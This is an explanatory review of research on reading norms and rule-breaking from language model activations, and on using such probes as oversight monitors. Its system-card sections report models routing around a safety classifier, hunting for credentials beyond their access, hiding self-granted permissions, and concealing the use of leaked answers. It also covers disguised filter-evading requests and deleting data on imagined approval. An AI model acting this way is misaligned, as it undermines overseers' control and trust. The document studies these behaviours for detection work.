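In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison. They studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, half of them base models and half tuned to follow instructions. For each of five moral foundations, they compared more than 200 one-sentence scenarios, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a play, with a similar number of violations of convention. The moral and conventional sentences were similar in length and did not differ consistently in automatic sentiment scores.

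At each layer, the researchers took the average activation for one foundation and subtracted the average for conventional violations. This controls for more than a comparison with neutral sentences does, but because both groups contain violations, it also removes much of what violations have in common. The resulting direction helps distinguish cruelty from bad manners, but it was not designed to distinguish either from harmless behaviour.

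Yu and colleagues then applied the directions to Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In the base models, the median AUROC ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority, and the best model averaged 0.66 over the five foundations. An AUROC of 0.61 means posts about authority scored, on average, only about 0.4 standard deviations above the comparison posts. Scores on these real posts therefore overlap heavily, although the researchers describe the foundations as highly separable. The AUROCs are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best layer for each direction using the same posts.

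The directions were also unstable in some models. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, moral posts scored lower than the comparison posts at 33% of layers, when they should have scored higher. Instruction tuning reduced this to 4%. In Qwen2.5 7B, however, tuning weakened the separation between moral and comparison posts for all five foundations. A probe that works on one version of a model may need retraining for the next.

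### Features that follow topics and words

Researchers can also look for norms with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can try to interpret. For each foundation, Yu and colleagues selected the ten features at each layer that best matched its direction. They used GPT-5.1 to describe the texts that activated each feature most, and human reviewers corrected about 8% of the descriptions.

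Many of these features respond to particular topics. One "care" feature responds to graphic suffering, and one strongly activating example describes rabbits dying from a maggot infestation, which may be nobody's fault. One "authority" feature responds to job titles such as "assistant professor", and a "fairness" feature responds to discussions of how strong medical evidence is. Searching an archive with these features would return a lot of harmless text.

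Other features respond to a single word. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) studied features that distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones. The moral prompts ended in "is morally", which would naturally be followed by a word such as "justified" or "wrong", and the neutral ones ended in phrases such as "is typically". The researchers swapped the last words of the prompts and measured the average activation of 91 of these features in Llama 3.2 1B.

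| Content of the prompt | Last word | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | "morally" | 0.150 |
| Moral | "typically" | 0.007 |
| Neutral | a neutral word | 0.001 |
| Neutral | "morally" | 0.096 |

The features responded mainly to the word "morally" and hardly at all to the prompt's subject. Without the swap, they would have looked like excellent moral features.

Liga and colleagues also looked for the components that produce a moral verdict. They wrote pairs of phrases such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". They then tested attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. While a model processed the worse phrase, they replaced one head's output with its output from the better phrase and measured how much the verdict changed. In each of 14 models, they used a separate set of pairs to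 select the ten heads that stood out most for moral phrases.

These heads accounted for about the same share of the total effect in moral phrases as in phrases about prudence, etiquette, taste or evidence, so they are not specific to morality. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt ended in "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. Without that word, the heads also accounted for as large a share in phrases where something good or bad happens to a person. A detector built on them might therefore respond similarly to a burglary, which violates a norm, and a flood, which does not.

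### A contrast that isolates the violation

To isolate a norm violation, a pair of texts should describe the same act in the same words and with the same emotional tone, so that only the context makes one of them wrong. Reblitz-Richardson came closer to this with 200 pairs that keep the verb constant. In one pair, a girl lies to her parents to "protect" her brother or to "humiliate" him. In another, a judge accepts a gift to free an "innocent" or a "guilty" prisoner. A classifier that used only the words reached 63% accuracy, so the wording still partly indicated which text described a violation.

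In the harder test, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three types of pair, such as those that vary the motive, and reports that it transferred to a fourth type with almost none of the same contrasting words. This is evidence that the probe was not just recognising vocabulary. The distinction also became readable after about 5,000 training steps, compared with 1,000 for the simpler one between moral and neutral words. But "humiliate" is a more unpleasant word than "protect", so emotional tone could explain some of the result. Some pairs also lack a clear violation, such as one that contrasts giving bread to a "hungry" stranger with giving it to a "wealthy" one.

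Privacy norms suit this kind of comparison because the same information can be fine to share with one person and wrong to share with another. A clinic may send a diagnosis to the patient's doctor but not to her employer. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) wrote 500 pairs of scenarios that differed only in the recipient and the terms of sharing. They trained probes on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes' highest AUROC on scenarios from a separate privacy benchmark was 0.84.

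This is probably the best evidence here that a norm can be read from a model's activations. The successful probe is itself a single direction, w, so the researchers go too far in concluding that no single direction captures the norm. They base that conclusion on another method, which looks for the main direction of variation among the pairs and scored only 0.43. A more serious limitation is that each training text ended with a request for a judgement, so the probe may be reading an answer that the model works out only when asked.

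None of these comparisons also controls for rarity. A better design would end every story with the same sentence, such as "Mara took the umbrella and went home", and vary what comes before it.

| What the reader already knows | Wrong? | Rare? |
|---|---|---|
| Mara had brought the umbrella to work that morning. | No | No |
| Mara had won the umbrella in a raffle of lost property. | No | Yes |
| The umbrella was a colleague's. People there often took each other's, and the owners resented it. | Yes | No |
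| The umbrella was a colleague's. Nobody there had ever taken someone else's. | Yes | Yes |

The probe would read the activations at the end of the last sentence, which is identical in all four stories. The last two stories should score higher than the first two if the probe detects wrongness, while the second and fourth should score highest if it detects rarity. The researchers would also need people to rate the stories for emotional tone, and they should test the probe on other acts described in other words, because it could otherwise succeed by recognising the word "colleague".

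### Directions for plausibility

Rarity is a serious alternative explanation because models represent how plausible an event is. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that separate probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. They used sentences that Hu and colleagues had written for a comparison of surprisal across these categories. These sentences describe events such as someone baking a cake inside a freezer (impossible) or inside a sigh (inconceivable). They computed a direction for each pair of categories by averaging the differences in activations at the final full stop.

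The researchers tested each direction on new sentences by checking which sentence in a pair scored higher. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions did as well as sentence probability or better for every pair of categories tested, on average over three other collections of sentences. Results were mixed in smaller models. The impossible and inconceivable categories could not be compared because none of the collections contains both. Some of the sentences are deliberately misleading. For example, "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" makes no sense but contains related words, whereas the same sentence with "traveler" in place of "microscope" is merely unlikely. Probability was systematically wrong about such pairs, but the directions were usually right.

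The directions also matched people's judgements. The researchers scored each event along three of the directions and used the scores to predict how many people would call it possible. They made the same prediction from the sentence's probability. These are some of the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Someone is about to ... | People who said "possible" | Predicted from directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
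|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The plausibility directions did better than three random directions, so their advantage did not come only from using three scores instead of one. Scores along the direction separating probable from improbable events also correlated strongly with people's ratings of how likely an event was. Activations can therefore contain information about an event that the model's word probabilities obscure. The same could be true of norms, for which surprisal performed poorly.

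These directions also provide a way to check a norm probe. If u is a plausibility direction of length 1, researchers can remove it from the activations before they train the probe:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

If accuracy falls to chance, the probe was relying on plausibility. In the numerical example, suppose the first activation represents plausibility, so u = (1, 0). Removing it leaves only the second activation, and the AUROC falls from 0.94 to 0.76. The remaining signal would be evidence of something besides plausibility, although it could still be emotion.

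No study seems to have made this comparison, so it is unknown whether models have a norm direction distinct from the plausibility directions. Yu and colleagues' contrast between moral and conventional violations suggests that they might, because both kinds are probably unusual. But the two groups were not matched for plausibility, and the directions separate one kind of violation from the other.

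### When a model does not use what a probe can read

A probe can find information that does not influence what the model does. Activations carry information about many properties of a text, and only some of those properties affect any particular output. A probe may also combine weak signals in a way that no later layer does.

The privacy study found a large gap between what probes could read and what the models did. Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 200 role-playing scenarios, half of which called for keeping a secret. The model revealed private information in 42.5% of the 200 scenarios and followed the norm in the rest, so leaks were its only failures. If a leak counts as a failure only where the secret should have been kept, the model leaked in 85 of the 100 scenarios that called for secrecy.

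The researchers conclude that the model encodes the norm but does not act on it. However, they applied the probe to activations from prompts that asked for a judgement, while the leaks occurred in conversations that did not. The model may have represented sharing as inappropriate only when asked to judge it. Testing this would require applying the probe to the conversations in which the model leaked information. A high score would mean that the information about the norm was present but unused, while a low score would suggest that the model had not detected the violation.

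### Steering as a causal test

Steering tests whether a direction affects behaviour. Researchers add a multiple of the direction v to the activations while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

If v represents a concept that the model uses, the model's answers should shift predictably as α increases, while its other abilities stay intact. A random vector of the same length should not shift the answers in the same way.

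Yu and colleagues steered their models with vectors of up to 20% of the typical length of the activations. At the layer where steering worked best, answers to a questionnaire about moral values shifted roughly in proportion to the steering strength α in 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation. The effects could be modest. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B had a slope of 1.42, which means the strongest steering moves a rating by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points. Steering with sparse-autoencoder features usually had a larger effect on the questionnaire. These results show that the directions can influence which values a model endorses, but not that the model uses them to notice a violation in a text.

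In the privacy study, Wang and colleagues steered the model by adding three directions together, one each for the type of information, the recipient and the terms of sharing. This reduced the leak rate from 42.5% to 5%, but adding only one direction increased it. The directions came from texts that varied one of these elements at a time and were not labelled as right or wrong. Changing these representations can therefore reduce leaks, but the experiment does not identify a representation of the norm itself.

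Lepori and colleagues report preliminary steering results for plausibility. Gemma 2 2B normally completed "Someone fed the child with a" with words such as "spoon". Its completions included "new song" when the researchers steered it towards impossible events, and "smile" when they steered it towards inconceivable ones. Reblitz-Richardson also found that adding or removing moral-foundation directions changed a model's text, but treats this result as preliminary because the experiment did not include a comparison with random directions.

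A reliable steering effect may not be specific to morality. Liga and colleagues found one direction that shifted moral verdicts in all 14 of their models, but it shifted verdicts about etiquette, evidence and the quality of things just as much. Testing only moral questions could have made it look like a moral direction. They found a more specific effect in eight smaller models when they removed a direction associated with moral words or replaced it with one for another standard. In seven of these models, this weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2% to 11%, and affected other pairs less or not at all. Information specific to morality therefore seems to play a small part in these verdicts.

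A similar experiment could test whether a candidate norm direction matters when nobody has asked for a verdict. Researchers could add the direction to a model's activations while it translates the supplier's letter, and check whether the model begins to mention the payment to the inspector's brother. Adding the direction should not make the model comment on harmless oddities in the letter, and adding a random vector should not prompt either kind of comment. Researchers could also remove the direction from a model that normally mentions the payment. If the model then translates the letter just as accurately but no longer mentions the payment, it was probably using that direction to notice the bribe or to decide to report it.

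## Signals of rule-breaking in a model's own actions

A model that translates a supplier's letter mentioning a bribe is only reading about rule-breaking. Models that work as agents also edit files, run programs and send messages, so they can break rules themselves. If a model's activations reflect its own rule-breaking, researchers might be able to detect misconduct that the model does not mention.

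*System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on the abilities and safety of its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes an attempt to do this. The rules are mostly instructions, permissions and technical restrictions, such as limits on which files an agent may change. To hold a normative expectation about such a rule, a model would have to represent that the people who set the rule think the model ought to comply and may object if it doesn't. But a permission can also be missing by accident, and then perhaps nobody would mind if the agent worked around the restriction.

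### What a sparse autoencoder does

A single activation is hard to interpret because it usually helps to represent many unrelated concepts, which is why researchers use sparse autoencoders to re-express activations as features. In its basic form, the autoencoder first computes how active each feature is, then uses the features to rebuild the original activations:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

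Here h is the vector of activations at one token, fᵢ is the activity of feature i, and dᵢ is that feature's direction, with length 1. The network learns the directions and the other constants (eᵢ, bᵢ and c) by reducing this quantity over many tokens:

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises activity, so most features stay at zero for any given token. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

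Suppose a layer has two activations, the constant c is zero, and the autoencoder has learned three directions: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activations (3, 4) exactly as 3d₁ + 4d₂, with a total activity of 7, or as 5d₃, with a total activity of 5. The second version has a lower penalty and uses one feature instead of two. Real autoencoders usually have far more features than the layer has activations, so many concepts can each have their own direction.

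Researchers name a feature based on the texts in which it is most active and the words it makes more probable. The name is an interpretation and can be wrong. A feature called "guilt" tends to be active in text about guilt, but its activity does not establish that the model feels guilt.

### How Anthropic searched its training transcripts

Anthropic trained its autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through an intermediate version of Mythos Preview. The researchers listed concepts in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. An automated system built pairs of texts that differed in one of these concepts, and the researchers used the pairs to find features matching each concept. They also added features that had stood out in their studies of individual cases.

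They then took regular samples of transcripts from the later stages of training. A transcript records what the model read, wrote and did during a task. Its score for a feature was the feature's highest activation at any token:

score = max over tokens t of fᵢ(t)

The researchers flagged a transcript if its score was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set, a collection of transcripts used for comparison. Because the score is the maximum across tokens, one brief spike is enough to flag a transcript, which suits misconduct that takes only a moment in a long task. But longer transcripts have more chances to produce a spike by accident. If every token had the same small, independent chance of exceeding the threshold, and 1% of transcripts with 1,000 tokens were flagged, about 10% of transcripts with 10,000 tokens would be flagged.

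Next, a Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers removed clusters where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story with a deceitful character. They filtered the remaining clusters for worrying behaviour and read the worst ones themselves. The features narrowed the search, but a second model and human reviewers were needed to separate doing wrong from reading or writing about it.

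Anthropic sometimes fixed problems in training that this search had revealed, but it never used the feature activations directly as a training signal. If it had rewarded the model for keeping them low, the model could have earned the reward either by behaving better or by representing the same behaviour differently, and the latter would have made the detector useless.

The search found several kinds of misconduct. In one transcript, the model looked for files about how its work would be scored, and eventually found the grading criteria. A "strategic manipulation" feature was active while it searched. In another transcript, the model went beyond the tools it had for a web browser task, and features for "security bypass" and "snooping and stealthy investigation" were active.

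### Wrong, against the rules or merely risky

A third transcript from the search is harder to interpret. The task involved deleting files, but a bug in the training set-up had left the model without a tool for this, so it emptied the files instead. While it considered this plan, a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Anthropic accepts that the result was a valid solution, and a reviewer looking for acts that people would object to would probably call the feature's activation a false alarm. But Anthropic was also concerned that if training rewards an act the model represents as morally wrong, the model might learn to ignore restrictions in other situations.

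Two more episodes come from a separate study of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. For these, the researchers also used an activation verbalizer, an earlier version of the same model that they had trained to describe in words the content of the activations at one token. The verbalizer can make up details, so the researchers gave more weight to concepts that recurred in its descriptions at different tokens.

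In the first session, a safety classifier stopped the model from putting a dangerous permission setting into a script. A "policy violation" feature was active when the model wrote that the classifier was right. The model then planned an indirect way to achieve the same result. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active while it wrote out the plan, although the text mentioned none of these. The verbalizer, however, described the plan as a legitimate part of the task, and described leaving the setting to the user as "the right call". The classifier blocked this attempt too, and the model then wrote a script without the setting.

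In the second session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it lacked the necessary credentials. The user replied that it had managed before, and the model began searching for credentials in places where an agent would normally have no legitimate reason to look. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active, and the verbalizer described the attempt as "risky". Anthropic found no clear evidence in either signal that the model represented the search as explicitly wrong. Other active features related to persisting after failure and trying a fallback. Anthropic speculates that the drive to finish the task outweighed the risk.

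| What the model did | Limit | Signals in its activations | What the signals support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emptied files that it could not delete | A missing tool, due to a bug | Guilt and moral wrongdoing | The model associated the act with wrongdoing, even though the act may have been harmless. |
| Tried to get round a block on a setting | A safety classifier's decision | Policy violation, evasion and secrecy, but also legitimacy | The model represented a rule as broken, but not clearly the act as wrong. |
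| Searched for credentials | The limits of its access | Security risk and unsafe code | The model represented the act as risky, but not clearly as wrong. |

Representing that an act breaks a rule is different from judging the act wrong. Someone who crosses an empty road on red at night knows the rule and may see nothing wrong with breaking it. People can also judge an act wrong when no rule forbids it. Both differ from a normative expectation. A "policy violation" feature may represent only that a rule was broken.

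The session with the blocked setting is the clearest example of this difference. The features indicate that the model was getting around a check, but the evidence that it considered this legitimate is weak. That evidence comes from the verbalizer's descriptions, which can be wrong, and the model had just written that the block was justified. The descriptions might also reflect a justification that the model was constructing for an act it represented as wrong.

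An experiment could separate these possibilities by varying the context of the same action. An agent could empty the same files when the owner has allowed it, when the owner has forbidden it, and when nobody has mentioned it. In each case, the files could be either worthless copies or somebody's only record of their work. A feature for broken rules should depend on what the owner said. A feature for wrongness should also depend on the loss, and should be weak when the owner has knowingly agreed to that loss. To test for a normative expectation, the experimenters could add a written rule that everyone in the office, including its author, considers obsolete.

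### When the model conceals what it did

In a few cases, early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then hid it. In one of the two cases Anthropic examined, the model gave itself permissions it was not supposed to have and then removed the traces. Its stated reason, to keep later file comparisons tidy, was plausible, but features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, and the verbalizer's output described a "cleanup to avoid detection".

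The other case is more informative because the same transcript contains both an accident and a deliberate act. The model had been told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While working on an unrelated problem, it ran a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. The model submitted the answer without disclosing how it had found it, and gave a margin of error wide enough not to look suspicious. Features for avoiding suspicion were active as it did so.

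The instruction had been there from the start, so the timing suggests that the features were responding to more than the general topic of forbidden data. But the model's written reasoning also changed. The model wrote that the margin should be "tight but not implausibly tight", so a reader could have found the deception without the activations. In the session with the blocked setting, the text did not mention concealment, so the features added information.

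Asking a model to report its own violations does not fully replace this kind of evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes a test in which agents came across leaked answers while working. When the instructions called using such answers "cheating", all the Claude models tested were less likely to mention in their final explanation that they had used them. Even when the instructions explicitly asked for a report, Mythos 5 failed to give one in about 25% of the episodes in which it had seen leaked information. When someone asked afterwards, the models admitted to it in the vast majority of cases.

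### Why the cases do not measure a detector's accuracy

These cases do not show what share of violations the features detect. The search examined only transcripts that a feature had already flagged, so reviewers never saw violations that lacked a strong signal. To measure the share, researchers would have to find all the violations in a random sample of transcripts by other means, then count how many had also triggered a feature. The false-alarm rate is also unknown, because Anthropic does not report how many harmless transcripts the features flagged or how many clusters it discarded.

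The study of coding sessions has the opposite problem, because the researchers began with sessions in which the model had misbehaved and then looked for active features. An autoencoder can have so many features that a search of any transcript may turn up a few with suggestive names. The evidence would be more convincing if the researchers chose the features in advance and compared how active they were in these sessions and in harmless ones containing the same kinds of commands. Harmless sessions can also involve a lot of unsafe code, for instance when an agent repairs a security flaw.

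The cases also come from various early versions of the model. Anthropic believes that overly aggressive actions were much rarer and less severe in the final version, and it did not observe the concealment in that version. The internal signals can also change during training. The researchers found that strengthening or weakening the same feature often had different effects at different stages.

### What happened when researchers strengthened the features

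One might expect that steering a model towards a feature associated with rule-breaking would make it break more rules. Anthropic often found the reverse.

The researchers had the model continue the session in which it had searched for credentials. They repeated this many times, strengthening or weakening the "unsafe and risky code" feature. Both changes reduced the searching. With the feature weakened, the model did not consider searching for credentials and worked on the task by ordinary means. With the feature strengthened, it often called the task unsafe and refused to continue. This happened at strengths well below those that made its output incoherent.

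In some other situations, a moderate increase led to more misconduct and a larger one to refusal. Anthropic's explanation is that such a feature both represents the content of the forbidden act, which makes the idea more available to the model, and carries a negative association. When the feature is weakly active, the content can dominate and the model may carry out the act, but strong activation can cause the negative association to trigger a refusal.

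Anthropic supported the negative association by comparing the feature with directions for many emotions. The ten most similar directions were all for negative and agitated emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". The cosine similarity for these three was only 0.13, but two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would usually have a similarity even closer to 0, so the result is probably not due to chance. The ten emotions also resemble one another, so they are not ten independent pieces of evidence. The two-role account fits the results, but the researchers have not identified the mechanism that would turn a strong negative association into a refusal.

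If the account is right, high activity in such a feature does not reliably indicate misconduct, because it may also occur when a model recognises a dangerous option and rejects it. A monitor that flags the highest activations could collect many transcripts in which the model behaved well, so reviewers would still have to check what the model did in each one.

The researchers took real sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. They cut each session off just before the destructive act and had the model continue from there. Unexpectedly, strengthening the emotion directions for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Strengthening frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, as did strengthening character traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist".

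The same pattern appeared without steering. In the steps before a destructive act, positive emotion directions were more active, and negative ones less active, than in similar sessions where the model stopped to think. The comparison with harmless sessions makes this stronger evidence than the individual cases. The result also suggests that a monitor looking for guilt or distress could miss some of the most damaging actions, because the model may show no internal sign of hesitation before taking them.

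### Later models

In later system cards, Anthropic extended the search and found more cases in which a model's activations did not match what it wrote. For the *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, the researchers also worked in reverse, starting from transcripts that other methods had flagged. They gave a Claude model tools for examining the activations, and it looked for places where these seemed to conflict with Opus 4.8's stated reasoning. In one case, Opus 4.8 described an image that was not there while a "missing attachment" feature was active. In another, it gave up a correct claim because the user objected, while a "not legitimate" feature was active. Both cases are closer to dishonesty than to breaking an explicit rule.

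By June, the researchers had switched from features to trained probes, which they ran on every transcript for most of Mythos 5's later training. As before, they did not train directly on the scores. They combined the probes with a natural language autoencoder, a newer system that includes an activation verbalizer. In one test, Mythos 5 had instructions not to access the internet directly. After a first attempt failed, it wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, but it disguised its next request so that a filter would not recognise it. The verbalizer's output described this as a deliberate attempt to bypass the filter.

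Anthropic warns that such descriptions are not reliable readings of a model's thoughts. On their own, they indicate that the model associates its situation with a concept, but not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. Probe names can also mislead. A probe for "feeling bored" flagged a transcript in which the model had copied a reference solution and presented the result as ordinary engineering. The flag led reviewers to the questionable behaviour, but the probe's name did not explain what was wrong.

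Most frequency estimates are for a related signal, the model's representation that its work will be graded. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and ran the verbalizer on 50 random tokens in each. In about 5% of episodes, the verbalizer found signs of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned, though Anthropic does not trust the method to give precise rates. For Mythos 5, the verbalizer's results tended to agree with those of separate probes for the same concept in the programming tasks where the signal was common. The researchers also tried to measure the concept with sparse autoencoders but failed. They suspect that either the autoencoders had no suitable feature or the method of interpreting features could not find it.

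Much of this evidence depends on Claude models examining other Claude models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that agreement between evaluators from the same family may reflect shared assumptions. This problem could affect both the sorting of transcripts and the verbalizer's descriptions. If a Claude model considers a workaround acceptable, a related model reviewing the transcript may overlook it for the same reason. Human reviewers can correct this only in the cases they see.

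Outside testers have found mismatches between models' reasoning and behaviour without looking at activations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether models would continue a task in which they had already begun to sabotage safety research. Reasoning and output diverged in 15.6% of cases for Mythos 5 and 1.6% for Opus 5, so a monitor that reads only a model's reasoning could be much less dependable for one model than for another.

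The July card also describes a kind of case that would be hard for any detector of rule-breaking. Opus 5 tried to delete data from a live database, and a policy blocked the attempt. The model considered leaving the operation to the user but used a workaround instead. Just before it acted, the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as having approved the deletion, although the user had not. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported the same pattern.

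That card also lists "awareness of wrongdoing" among its findings, for cases where the model did something it represented as wrong or against the rules and described it as routine. The category combines the two judgements that the earlier episodes had separated, so it does not show how often the model represented an act as wrong and how often only as forbidden. Anthropic does not consider any of the findings a sign of significant misalignment. The imagined approvals may matter more for detection than the cases of awareness, because a model that represents an act as permitted may produce no signal of rule-breaking, even when a person reading the transcript would see at once that nobody gave permission.

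## What it would take to use these detectors for oversight

People can often tell from a transcript that an agent acted without permission, but nobody can read every transcript. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation of one hacking incident in which the AI agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long. The investigators, from the evaluation organisation METR, spent roughly $400,000 having AI models do much of the reading. For routine oversight, a detector would have to pick out the few cases that a person should see from a much larger set of transcripts.

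Those cases are value-relevant anomalies, unusual events that matter because they bear on harm, rules or rights. Reviewers can list some kinds in advance, such as bribery or leaked medical records, but not all of them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that a model trained for long tasks had failed in new ways that the company's existing tests did not cover. OpenAI paused access to the model and later added monitoring of trajectories, meaning complete sequences of actions. Detecting norm violations also calls for looking at complete sequences, because ten small gifts to the same inspector may amount to a bribe even if no single gift stands out.

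### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a million cases contain 100 violations, and a detector has a 90% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. It catches 90 violations, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless cases, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. If π is the share of cases that are violations, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

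| False-alarm rate | Violations caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

Raising the hit rate barely reduces the share of alarms that are false. At a 1% false-alarm rate, even a detector that caught all 100 violations would be wrong in 99% of its alarms. The threshold therefore has to be high enough to exclude nearly all harmless cases, but then the detector misses more violations unless it is extremely good. If the scores of violations and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of violations requires an AUROC of about 0.995 at a 1% false-alarm rate and about 0.9998 at a 0.01% rate. A detector with an AUROC of 0.96, which would be among the better ones in the earlier sections, would catch only about 11 of the 100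 violations at the 0.01% rate.

The frequency of violations matters just as much. If one case in 100 were a violation instead of one in 10,000, 48% of the alarms from the detector with a 1% false alarm rate would be correct. The same program could therefore be useful for checking payments to officials, if violations are common enough there, but useless for checking all of a company's email, where they are rarer.

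Confirming that a false-alarm rate is low also takes a lot of data. If a detector flags none of n harmless cases, the tester can with 95% confidence rule out only rates above about 3/n. Confirming a rate below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 harmless cases with no false alarms. These should include many odd but harmless cases, like the woman on stilts, or the measured rate will be too low.

### Checking in stages

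A single detector doesn't have to reach 0.01% alone. A cheap detector can read everything and pass suspicious cases to a slower, more accurate one, which passes the worst of them to a person. If the two detectors make independent errors, their rates multiply:

h = h₁ × h₂ and f = f₁ × f₂

For example, a cheap first detector with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate would send 50,090 of the million cases to the second detector. If the second detector caught 95% of the violations it received and flagged 0.2% of the harmless cases, a person would receive about 190 cases, including about 90 real violations.

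Assuming that the two detectors err independently is optimistic, though. The first detector has already flagged the harmless cases that reach the second, so the second will probably flag a larger share of them than it would of ordinary traffic. If it flagged 2% of them, the person would receive about 1,000 false alarms, and only 8% of all alarms would be real. The two detectors should therefore rely on different information. The first also needs a low threshold, because later steps can't catch a violation that it misses.

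*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system like this, which Anthropic built to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the model's activations during every exchange. If its score is high enough, a separate language model also examines the exchange, and the final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the separate model at 0.45. When the researchers ran the system on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the separate model, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. It needed about 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's previous system.

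The 0.05% includes correct flags, so it is not strictly a false-alarm rate. If one query in 10,000 had been a violation, at most 20% of the flags could have been correct. The researchers do not report what share of violations in this traffic the system caught, since measuring that would require finding the ones it missed. They measured robustness instead by having people attack the system, and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. This is good evidence about determined attackers, but it does not show what share of ordinary violations the system would catch.

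The probe has to score a reply while the model is still writing it, although each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless question and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's score for the shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by giving the prediction error at each token t a weight of

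wₜ = exp(zₜ) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

where z is the probe's score before it becomes a probability, averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd token cannot trigger a flag. If z is −4 in the opening and 3 in the harmful part, each harmful token counts about 1,100 times as much as each opening token. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless at almost no cost.

On a collection of past attacks, combining the probe with the separate model worked better than using either alone. Their scores were also less correlated than the scores of two separate models, which supports using detectors that draw on different information.

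### Performance on new kinds of input

A monitor will receive inputs that its developers did not train it on. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, using probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they resemble the questions that security professionals ask every day. The table compares a simple linear probe with the probe the researchers selected for further tests and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they asked to classify each request. They trained both probes only on short texts and conversations.

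| Type of input | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary requests with very long texts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Misses** | | | |
| Short harmful requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests in very long texts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
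| Harmful conversations of several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Newly disguised harmful requests | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe missed nearly every harmful request in a long text because it averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose a text of 900,000 tokens contains 100 harmful ones that each score 5, while the rest score −1. The average is −0.999, which looks harmless. The selected probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

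score = max over t of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ)

Here vⱼ is the score of token j, αⱼ is a weight computed from that token's activations, and the sums cover the ten tokens ending at t. In the example, the highest average is still 5. The same change would help detect a bribe that takes up one sentence in a year of correspondence. As before, the drawback is that long texts can get high scores by accident. One probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens flagged 44% of the long ordinary requests.

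At a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, the selected probe would flag 7,000 of every million ordinary requests, so it too needs a second check. Kramár and colleagues sent only the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had slightly lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since used probes informed by this work in Gemini.

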